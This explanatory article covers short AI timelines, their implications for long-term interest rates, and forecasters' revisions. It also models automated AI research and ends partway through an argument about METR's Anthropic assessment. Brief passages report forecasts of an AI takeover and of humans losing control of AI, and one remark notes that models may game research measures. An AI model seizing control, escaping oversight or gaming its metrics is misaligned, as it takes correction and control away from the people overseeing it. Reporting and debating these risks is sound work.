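# Disagreements over short AI timelines and what they imply for interest rates and asset prices

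## What is being disputed, and what do the terms mean?

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as matching people at nearly all mental work. They long mattered mainly to AI researchers, but since 2023 economists have argued over them too. A technology that could multiply the world's output or kill everyone should matter to anyone who lends money for thirty years. Investors who make such loans set the prices of long-term government bonds, and the most direct reading of those prices is that most of these investors aren't planning for either outcome.

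Forecast timelines have become very short. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recently came to expect AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, as he writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, gave an even shorter forecast in an interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), of a one-in-three chance within a year if nobody slows down. In a Mercatus Center podcast recorded in March, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), the economist Basil Halperin pointed out that people in San Francisco are moving tens of billions of dollars, and their own careers, because they believe something like another industrial revolution is close.

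Bond investors look calmer. On 2 December 2026, they were lending to the US government for thirty years at 3.28% a year above inflation, according to the Federal Reserve's *H.15 Selected Interest Rates* (2026). That is high by recent standards. The same rate averaged 1.42% in January 2023, and in FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), its monthly average never exceeded 2.73% between February 2010 and May 2026. But it's still consistent with a fairly ordinary economy. When Halperin spoke, the rate was 2.75%, which he called the highest in 20 or 25 years, but within historical norms and nothing like what would follow if markets shared the beliefs common in San Francisco. The reasoning is that people who expect to be far richer soon, or dead, have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more. The rate has risen by about half a point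 since then, which makes the puzzle slightly smaller.

### Three separate questions

People who argue about AI timelines and asset prices often treat three questions as one: when AI with a given ability will exist, how fast that ability will change what the economy produces, and whether bond and share prices reflect either.

Someone can expect a laboratory to have extremely capable AI in 2028 and also think that hospitals, courts and building sites will take twenty years to make much use of it. Economists worry in particular about bottleneck tasks, which machines can't yet do and which limit total output however cheap everything else becomes. An investor who holds both views has no strong reason to demand a higher rate on a ten-year loan. The absence of a rise in long-term rates is therefore weak evidence, on its own, against the 2028 date, though it is stronger evidence against the claim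 that most people will be enormously richer by the mid-2030s.

The probability that AI will be able to do most knowledge work can be much higher than the probability that it will soon replace the people doing that work. A thread on the blog Astral Codex Ten began with a claim that there was a 25% chance that by 2027 AI would be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, with separate odds on how long the economy would take to absorb it. A commenter multiplied the two probabilities and got a one-in-sixteen chance that AI would replace half of all knowledge-work positions by 2030.

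### Time until what?

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed a rush of revised timelines in November and titled one section "Time Until What?" That question has at least four common answers.

Holden Karnofsky defines *transformative AI* as AI that changes human life at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This definition concerns effects, so an AI could qualify without matching every human ability. Economists narrow it so that they can model it. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) distinguish two versions. Their "aligned" version, in which AI does what people want, pushes growth of world output above 30% a year, a pace that economists call explosive growth. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in under three years, compared with about twenty-three years at 3%. Their "unaligned"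 version causes human extinction. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, by Andrews and Farboodi (2026), uses a much weaker definition, a large and sustained impact on living standards, particularly through consumption or existential risk. Investors could consistently take this kind of transformative AI seriously while giving almost no weight to 30% growth. Halperin said in March that growth of 5% a year would be astounding but hard to infer from interest rates, which he thinks can rule out only the extreme scenario on a short horizon.

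*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive work. This is the vaguest of the four terms, because "matches", "nearly all" and "work" can each be interpreted in different ways. *Superintelligence* is AI more competent than the best human experts in every field. *Full automation* is the point at which machines can do all economically valuable work, including physical work. Surveys of AI researchers have used a stricter definition, under which unaided machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

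Suppose that Anna and Ben agree on every technical detail. Both expect AI to be able to do nine in ten office jobs in 2029, and robots to be able to rewire a house or nurse a patient more cheaply than a person in 2039. Anna defines AGI by knowledge work, as the blog thread did, so she gives the date 2029. Ben uses the survey wording and gives 2039. Their AGI timelines are ten years apart only because they define AGI differently.

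Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, and Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree, but by far less than those dates suggest, because the dates are for different events. A superintelligent program couldn't do physical work such as bricklaying until somebody had built the robots. Patel also asked both of them about a single event, an intelligence explosion before 2029. (An intelligence explosion is a rapid run of progress in which AI that does AI research builds better AI, which does the research faster still.) Kokotajlo put the chance of one that yields AIs more competent than any human expert above 50%, and Erdil put it at around 20%.

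Patel expects AI to take over AI research soon. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he also rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities that most jobs require.

### What a date in a forecast means

A single year is a poor summary of what a forecaster believes. A proper timeline is a probability distribution, a list of chances spread over possible dates, and two people can pull quite different "predictions" out of the same list. Here is an invented one:

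| Year of arrival | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 12% | 17% |
| 2029 | 9% | 26% |
| 2030 | 7% | 33% |
| 2031 | 5% | 38% |
| 2032 | 4% | 42% |
| 2033 | 4% | 46% |
| 2034 | 4% | 50% |
| 2035–2050 | 25% | 75% |
| After 2050, or never | 25% | 100% |

The *mode*, the single most likely year, is 2028. The *median*, the year by which arrival is as likely as not, is 2034. The *probability by a date* is the running total of the yearly probabilities, which reaches one in three by the end of 2030. A journalist could accurately report any of these, but a reader who saw only "2028" would badly misjudge the forecaster's confidence. The forecaster put 83% on arrival after 2028 or never, so the forecast won't have failed if 2028 ends without the predicted AI.

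AI forecasts tend to be skewed toward later dates because arrival can come only a few years earlier than expected but can come decades later. The skew is strongest for someone who thinks that each year carries the same chance of arrival, say 5%, if it hasn't happened yet. For that person, the most likely year is the next one, but the median is fourteen years away.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI compared trends in computing power with estimates of how much computation a brain performs. According to Chow and colleagues, Cotra put 10% on arrival before 2030 and 20% on arrival after 2100, with a median of 2050. Two years later Cotra moved the median to 2040. Whether a distribution this wide counts as a "short" or a "long" timeline depends on which part of it one means. People who hold *short timelines* in the usual sense think transformative AI is likely within a few years.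 Cotra didn't think so in 2020, but even a 10% chance within a decade is large enough to matter to an investor.

### Bonds, prices and yields

A bond is a loan that the lender can resell. A typical US government bond, or Treasury, pays a fixed sum every six months and returns the principal at *maturity*, the date on which the loan ends. The *yield* is the annual return to someone who buys at today's price and holds the bond until maturity. Because the promised payments are fixed, a buyer who pays less earns a higher yield, so price and yield move in opposite directions. Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 the yield on the 30-year Treasury fell by 0.006 percentage points while its price rose by 3/32 of a dollar, about nine cents, to $101.19 for each $100 of principal. Traders measure such changes in *basis points*, or hundredths of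 a percentage point, so the yield fell by 0.6 basis points.

The arithmetic is clearest for a zero-coupon bond, which makes one payment at the end and nothing before. If it pays $100 in *h* years and the yield is *y*, then

price = 100 / (1 + *y*)^*h*

At a yield of 3%, a government bond that makes a single payment of $100 in thirty years costs $41.20 today, because $41.20 growing at 3% for thirty years becomes $100. If the yield rises to 4%, a change of 100 basis points, the price drops to $30.83. The owner has lost about a quarter of the investment, though the government still owes $100. For a ten-year bond, the same rise in yield lowers the price from $74.41 to $67.56, or about 9%. Long bonds lose the most value when yields rise, so their owners have a strong motive to think about the 2040s and 2050s.

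A *nominal* yield is not adjusted for inflation. A *real* interest rate is what remains after subtracting expected inflation. The theory concerns real rates because it is about how much people can consume later, not how many dollars they will hold. Nobody can observe expected inflation directly, but *TIPS*, or Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, get around most of this problem. They are US Treasury bonds whose principal rises and falls with the Consumer Price Index, so their yields are quoted after inflation. At maturity, the Treasury pays the adjusted principal or the original, whichever is greater, according to the notes to FRED's *10-Year 0-1/8% Treasury Inflation-Indexed Note, Due 7/15/2026*. On 2 December 2026 the Federal Reserve listed yields of 5.42% for the ordinary 30-year Treasury and 3.28% for the 30-year TIPS. The difference, 2.14 percentage points, is roughly the inflation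 that investors expect, plus some payment for the risk of being wrong about it. TIPS yields are an imperfect measure of real rates because they also depend on how easily the bonds trade.

The distinction between nominal and real yields matters for explaining why bond yields have risen. In September 2026, CBS News' *Why the bond market is freaking out* described investors who feared inflation and the rate increases the Federal Reserve might make in response. Inflation fears alone should push up nominal yields and leave TIPS yields about where they were. But Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, compared nominal and TIPS yields on ten-year bonds and found that most of the rise since late February came from real yields. Central bankers watch a related quantity, the *natural rate of interest* or r*, which is the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks to the economy had faded.

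Beliefs about AI are harder to infer from share prices than from government bonds. A share price depends on both expected profits and the rate at which investors discount them, and that rate includes an *equity premium*, the extra return that people want for holding something riskier than a safe bond. A Treasury bond's promised payments are the same whether AI companies thrive or go bankrupt. Andrews and Farboodi chose government bonds for their study to avoid having to separate expected profits from the discount rate.

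### What an efficient market would and wouldn't reveal

The dispute about markets began with *AGI and the EMH*, a post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish on the Effective Altruism Forum, dated 10 January 2023. They argued that either explosive growth or a serious risk of extinction would raise long-term real interest rates, and that rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for the next 30 to 50 years, or markets were badly underestimating it and anyone who recognised this could profit. By November they had turned the post into an academic paper.

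The "EMH" in the title stands for the *efficient market hypothesis*, the claim that asset prices already reflect available information. They do so because investors trade for profit. An investor who thinks 30-year bonds are overpriced sells them, which lowers the price, and keeps selling until the price looks right. Once enough investors have done this, nobody should expect to make money systematically by trading on public information.

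The efficient market hypothesis allows for prices to be wrong. Chow and colleagues write that today's price is "almost certainly wrong", and that the hypothesis is only that nobody knows in which direction. Their version covers public information, so prices may not reflect what AI companies know and keep secret. The typical bondholder also doesn't need to have an opinion about superintelligence for the hypothesis to hold. Prices reflect something like an average of investors' views weighted by their wealth, and "the market expects" is shorthand for that average.

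Another difficulty is the *joint hypothesis problem*, which Eugene Fama pointed out in 1970. Showing that a price is wrong requires a theory of what it should be, so any test of the market also tests the theory. Suppose a forecaster calculates that real rates would be 6% if investors expected transformative AI soon, but the actual rate is 3.28%. The difference could mean that investors have considered the matter and disagree, that they haven't considered it, or that the forecaster is wrong about how AI affects interest rates.

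Chow and colleagues still think market efficiency is a reasonable starting assumption, and they cite some striking cases. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, stock market investors seem to have identified the responsible firm before any definitive information was public. But that case involved one company and an event that had already happened. Forecasting an unprecedented technology over thirty years is much harder, and Chow and colleagues list the accuracy of markets over long horizons among the subjects that still need research.

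Looking at changes in prices instead of their level avoids part of the problem. An *event study* tests whether prices move unusually around the dates of a certain kind of news. Andrews and Farboodi ran one on 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025 and found that long-term yields fell around them. If the releases made investors expect transformative AI sooner, the simple version of the 2023 argument predicts that yields would have risen.

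## Who expects transformative AI soon, and who does not?

In early November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Within days, Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought their forecast dates forward, one of the biggest changes of mind that year. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) gives METR's report as the biggest single reason.

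All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly the point at which an AI company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human team without AI. They also put between 35% and 65% on "top-expert-dominating AI" before 2028, meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is the group's definition of AGI, though it's close to what Patel calls superintelligence. Kokotajlo uses superintelligence for something stronger, which he defined in a Lawfare podcast recorded in August 2026 as AI that is better than the best humans at everything and also faster and cheaper.

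Paul Christiano was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI, when he told Patel there was a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. He meant systems that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed.

Patel's date of 2030 is less exact, and he thinks 2027 is plausible. He expects AIs as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months, and thinks automated research would then fit a great deal of progress into a single year. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but he changed his mind over about three months.

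By April 2025, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, or by about early 2030, according to Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in *AI 2027* (2025). Anthropic also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from late 2025, Redwood Research gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all but puts the chance of its coming true at about 6%. Company leaders have an obvious motive to sound optimistic, though Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that they had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months.

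| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Probability or date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Likely, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, before 2028 | 35–65%, on the same condition |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion that yields AIs more competent than any human expert, before 2029 | Above 50% |
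| Erdil | November 2026 | The same event | Around 20% |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year | One in three, if nobody slows down |
| Patel | November 2026 | AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly 2027 |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | By April 2025 | AGI | Within five years |
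| Redwood Research | Late 2025 | "Powerful AI" by early 2027 | About 6% |

### Kokotajlo and Erdil in November 2026

The two forecasters with the most directly comparable numbers are Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel published a conversation between them on 27 November. He had expected a debate, but they agreed on much more than he'd thought.

Erdil said that the main difference between them, and also between him and Christiano, is how much each believes in a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, the stock of chips stays fixed and the supply of real-world data stays roughly fixed, but AIs find more efficient ways to use them, which produces better AIs that find further improvements. This loop continues through many orders of magnitude of improvement before it fizzles out, and might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence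 for this is too thin to justify high confidence, and put its probability at "maybe" 10–20% over the next three years. The figure of around 20% before 2029 comes from Patel's summary and is the top of Erdil's own range.

Kokotajlo said that people will probably lose control of AI in a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially. He was correcting Patel, who had introduced him as believing that AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. He thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027, though he said it might take until 2028 or 2029. After that, he expected progress to accelerate, probably by a lot, and the weaknesses of current systems, such as needing far more data than a person does, to disappear fairly quickly.

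Patel's summary says Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Given those remarks and the 35–65% range that Kokotajlo's group gives for top-expert-dominating AI before 2028, this is best read as roughly even odds, not a confident prediction.

Both men thought their probabilities were not hugely different. They agreed that on either estimate the situation is extreme enough that society needs a workable plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty might be necessary. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development. They also disagreed about how well AIs would treat people they vastly outnumber and outthink, and about how reassuring it is that today's AIs mostly seem pretty nice.

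Their predictions for 2027 differ enough to test. Kokotajlo thinks superintelligence may well arrive that year, while Erdil expects AIs that can beat any video game on Steam, the online games store, and control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. That would be impressive by any earlier standard, but far short of AI that can run a hospital or build a power station.

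Erdil's 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 is consistent with a median of 2040 for full automation. Suppose that every such explosion would lead to full automation by 2040. Then explosions before 2029 account for 20 of the 50 percentage points that Erdil puts on full automation by that date. The other 30 come from the 80% of cases with no explosion before 2029, and in those cases full automation needs a chance of only about 4% a year over the following eleven or twelve years. Erdil's forecast combines a moderate chance of extremely fast change with a long, slow tail, and the median conveys only the slow tail.

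### How the authors of *AI 2027* revised their dates

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario in which companies automate AI research in 2027 and an intelligence explosion follows. Its title misled many people, because the authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year but their medians were later. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031.

When the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, newspapers reported that a leading expert had pushed back the date at which AI might destroy humanity. According to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several of those stories compared the old most likely year with a new median, or mistook a model run that used Lifland's assumptions for Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo did move his forecast later, by about two and a half years between April 2025 and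 January 2026, but comparing a most likely year with a median made the change look bigger than it was.

The same document gives the two men's medians for AGI back to 2018 and 2021. The April 2026 dates below are the January figures moved by the shift of "about 1.5 years" reported in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| When the forecast was current | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
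|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| End of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Some of the early entries are reconstructions. For example, the 2070 figure is Lifland's guess at the median that would go with Kokotajlo's 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040. The overall pattern is still clear enough. Lifland's estimate fell by about thirty years between 2021 and 2025, while most of the drop in Kokotajlo's came before 2021. In November 2020 Kokotajlo already gave roughly even odds that a "point of no return" would come by 2030, and after five years of revisions his date had barely changed.

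In 2026, by contrast, the group shortened its timelines, mainly because AI's programming ability had improved faster than it expected. In the group's April update, Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

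In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their timelines slightly and added a simple way of estimating when that milestone will arrive. They start from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assume that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate. If uplift today is *u*, the doubling time is *D* months and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, then

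months remaining = *D* × log₂(19 / (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's central guesses were an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months. Reaching the automated coder would then take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026, which puts it in May 2028. This date depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. Surveys of Anthropic employees suggested a doubling time nearer 3.5 months, after the group corrected for an unusually strong model, and this would bring the date forward to November 2027. An earlier METR study found a lower uplift, between 1.04 and 1.2. Starting from 1.2 with Kokotajlo's doubling time would delay the automated coder to the spring of 2029, though METR thought its figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

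Kokotajlo was struck that this method and two others, one based on the length of the tasks AI can complete and one on AI companies' revenue, gave basically the same answer, and this made him somewhat more confident. As a fourth check, he compared actual progress with *AI 2027*. It seemed to be moving at about 75% of the scenario's speed, which would put the automated coder in mid-2027. The agreement is some evidence, but the same person chose the inputs for all of the methods, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says in a note that the authors may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

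After METR's report came out, Lifland and colleagues calculated that it implied AI had sped up overall progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times the historical rate. In August, even the most aggressive of their model's forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. He had also given a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, so his central estimate moved earlier by about a year or more in under three months.

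The group's model may have been much too slow, as the group thinks, or METR's estimate may be too high. The group's simple extrapolations of recent trends now mostly point to dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. But METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up from all causes were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and it only guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Since one report moved the forecast this far, the next could move it back. The group wrote quickly because it thought the matter urgent, and it warned of possible errors in the modelling, though it doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions.

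### Longer timelines, and how far Erdil has moved

In April 2025 Erdil was much more sceptical than he is now. He and Tamay Besiroglu had just founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, and Patel asked them when AI would be able to replace a remote worker. Erdil said around 2045 for everything that people can do remotely. Besiroglu thought it would happen perhaps five years sooner.

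They reached those dates by counting breakthroughs. Besiroglu argued that over the previous decade or so, developers had increased the computing power behind the largest models by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The models had gained a few big new abilities in that time, first at complex games, then with language, then at reasoning and coding, or about one for every three orders of magnitude. Matching people at all remote work might need several more, such as keeping to a goal over long periods or understanding images and sound as well as text. But computing power could grow by perhaps three or four more orders of magnitude before data centres and chip factories took up a sizeable share of the world's output. At the old rate, that growth would produce one more big ability, or slightly more.

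Patel objected that language models might already be the big missing piece, with the remaining abilities comparatively easy to add. Erdil replied that people could have said something similar about AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, and that attempts to extend it to mathematics had not worked well. He added that models were still very far from being able to pick up and play a newly released Steam game. When Patel asked what would change their minds, Besiroglu said it would be "a substantial update" if an AI could finish an arbitrary game it had never seen, with no tutorials to learn from.

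Erdil now expects AI to beat any game on Steam within about a year. This is close to Besiroglu's test, though it may not require the game to be unfamiliar. Erdil's date for automation has also moved from 2045 to 2040, which is a bigger change than it appears because the 2045 date was for remote work alone. Full automation normally includes physical work too, so the 2040 date probably covers a harder task. In 2025, according to Patel, Erdil and Besiroglu didn't think an intelligence explosion was plausible at all, but Erdil now gives one up to a 20% chance within three years.

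The gap between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's views has narrowed accordingly. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil recalled that their timelines were about a factor of ten apart in a November 2023 dialogue. Their probabilities for an intelligence explosion before 2029 now differ by a factor of two or three.

Forecasters who expect capable AI to arrive late may expect its economic effects even later. The *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives Erdil's median date for US growth above 5% a year as roughly 2055 to 2060, a decade or more after the remote-work date he gave Patel in 2025. He has since changed his views on AI's abilities considerably, so his growth forecast may well be outdated too.

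Other sceptics accept that AI is powerful and mainly dispute how quickly it will matter. In Bankless' *AI DEBATE*, held in 2025, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued against Kokotajlo that AI will stay controllable and will reshape society slowly. A much longer timeline comes from extending the trend in the share of the economy that AI has automated, a method Erdil attributed to the economist Robin Hanson. That share was still very small in 2025, so the method implies that transformative AI is centuries away. Erdil and Besiroglu rejected this method, and also rejected extending the trend in AI's abilities to 2027 or 2030.

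### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Christiano and the AI Futures Project make their November figures conditional on developers not slowing down. Patel gives his 2030 date without that condition, and he doesn't mention one when he summarizes Erdil's numbers.

The condition is fairly new for Kokotajlo's group. Until August, its supporting documents implied that the forecasts allowed for events such as government intervention, but the authors hadn't thought much about such events, and some explicitly assumed they wouldn't happen. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* made every forecast conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Comparisons between the group's earlier and later dates are therefore slightly unreliable, though the change is far too small to explain the jump in November.

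*AI 2040*, a scenario the group published in the summer of 2026 as a recommendation rather than a forecast, illustrates how much difference a slowdown could make. In it, the United States and China agree to hold AI development back, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he considered even 2030 "a bit of a long timeline scenario", while it was the median estimate for Thomas Larsen, the co-author who led the project.

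Investors need an unconditional probability, so they have to combine a conditional forecast, such as Christiano's one in three, with the chance that its condition holds. An investor who sees a 40% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out superintelligence within the year would put the overall probability at 0.6 × 1/3, or 20%. Two people who agree with Christiano about the technology could therefore give quite different odds of superintelligence by next winter if only one of them expects governments to step in.

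## Will AI that does AI research bring it within a few years?

The shortest timelines depend on AI taking over AI research. If it does, several years of progress might happen in one. Patel still thinks that current models lack basic learning abilities, but he now believes that AI can do AI research without them, and that this research will then lead to models that have them.

### Patel's argument from mathematics

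Patel starts with how quickly AI improved at mathematics. In 2023, language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. A year later they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition, and in 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In autumn 2026, AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

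The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel agrees but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either.

Patel then argues that AI research suits these systems even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians mostly want to understand things, and settling a long list of obscure conjectures doesn't help them much. AI companies want a recipe that trains a smarter model, or the same model for less money, and they don't need to know why it works. They can also check a recipe fairly easily, for example by measuring how well the model predicts text it wasn't trained on. Trying thousands of ideas and keeping whatever works could therefore be enormously valuable. Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Many researchers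 had already identified its main ingredient, attention, and Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

Finally, Patel expects AIs that are good at AI research to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which took about six years. He says GPT-6 does basically everything far better than GPT-3 did, though it is still a narrow system that can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. He thinks another jump of that size would produce systems that are capable in the general way people are and would soon overtake them.

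Cindy Wu objected on X to the claim that AI research is easy to check. She wrote that most of the work of building AGI is turning fuzzy goals into measures that a model can improve on without gaming them. Patel replied with some possible measures: how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and how quickly an AI trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He added that real advances tend to show up on many measures at once. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, for example, and it turned out to be good at generating images too.

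Wu also argued that somebody has to produce the data. Patel had paid for a study of this with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which compared training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pre-training (the first and broadest stage of training) than better designs did. But the data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate it artificially, which they could do without expertise in any other field. This is a good answer to Wu for pre-training, but it's less convincing for skills such as running a hospital, where it can take months to tell whether a decision was a good one.

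### When the loop speeds up and when it fizzles out

A simple model shows what has to be true for automated research to cause an explosion. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much a company can get out of a given stock of chips, and let *L* be research effort. Then

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *k* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and it's below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves.

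While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, *L* rises with *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing *L* with *A* makes the growth rate of *A* proportional to *A*^(λ−β). If λ/β is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. If it's below 1, each doubling takes longer, even though AI does all the research.

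Suppose that the first doubling takes six months. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, a ratio of 1.5, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. If the two exponents swap values, each takes 15% more. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient:

| Case | First doubling | Fifth | Tenth | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ/β = 1.5 | 6 months | 3.4 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| λ/β = 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
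| λ/β = 0.67 | 6 months | 10.4 months | 20.9 months | 121 months |
| λ/β = 1.5, with a fixed supply of chips for experiments | 6 months | 7.9 months | 11.2 months | 84 months |

Taken literally, the first case gives infinite efficiency after 46 months. Software can't be infinitely efficient, so β would have to rise at some point and end the explosion, but the model doesn't predict when.

The last row of the table shows the main objection to a software-only explosion, which is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. Suppose that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that research effort is the square root of labour times the square root of computing power. If the supply of chips is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises effort by only 41%, and λ/β has to exceed 2 instead of 1 for an explosion. A ratio of 1.5, which would cause an explosion if experiments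 were unlimited, then gives a gradual slowdown. If labour can't substitute for chips at all, extra researchers add nothing, because they have to wait for chips.

However, more efficient software can reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and better researchers waste fewer experiments. If each doubling of *A* also doubled the number of useful experiments a company could run on its chips, the limit would disappear and the threshold would go back to 1.

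Nobody knows the ratio well. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model gives a related estimate, the probability that improvements in AI's research judgement alone could keep progress speeding up. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports this probability as 51% before the paper's own data are added to the model. AI companies hold the best data for narrowing the range, and the one outside group that recently saw a lot of it couldn't publish most of what it learned.

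### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of work at the company by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous nineteen months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

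That number depends on how METR did the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning that models are nearing the maximum score, and they cover only well-specified tasks.

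Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. Anthropic's own figures give that judgement some support. The company had said publicly in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two, and that the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low.

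A doubled pace may sound modest next to Patel's six years in one. But Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that individual researchers must have sped up by far more than that. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Abilities grow because of both better algorithms and more training compute. METR is confident that faster growth in compute didn't cause the acceleration, so algorithms must account for it. If they used to supply between half and two-thirds of total growth, algorithmic progress has to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubts about the size and cause of the speed-up.
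2. Algorithmic progress needs both labour and experiments. If they matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Ideas get harder to find more quickly when progress is faster, so after several months the necessary speed-up is larger, perhaps 10 times.

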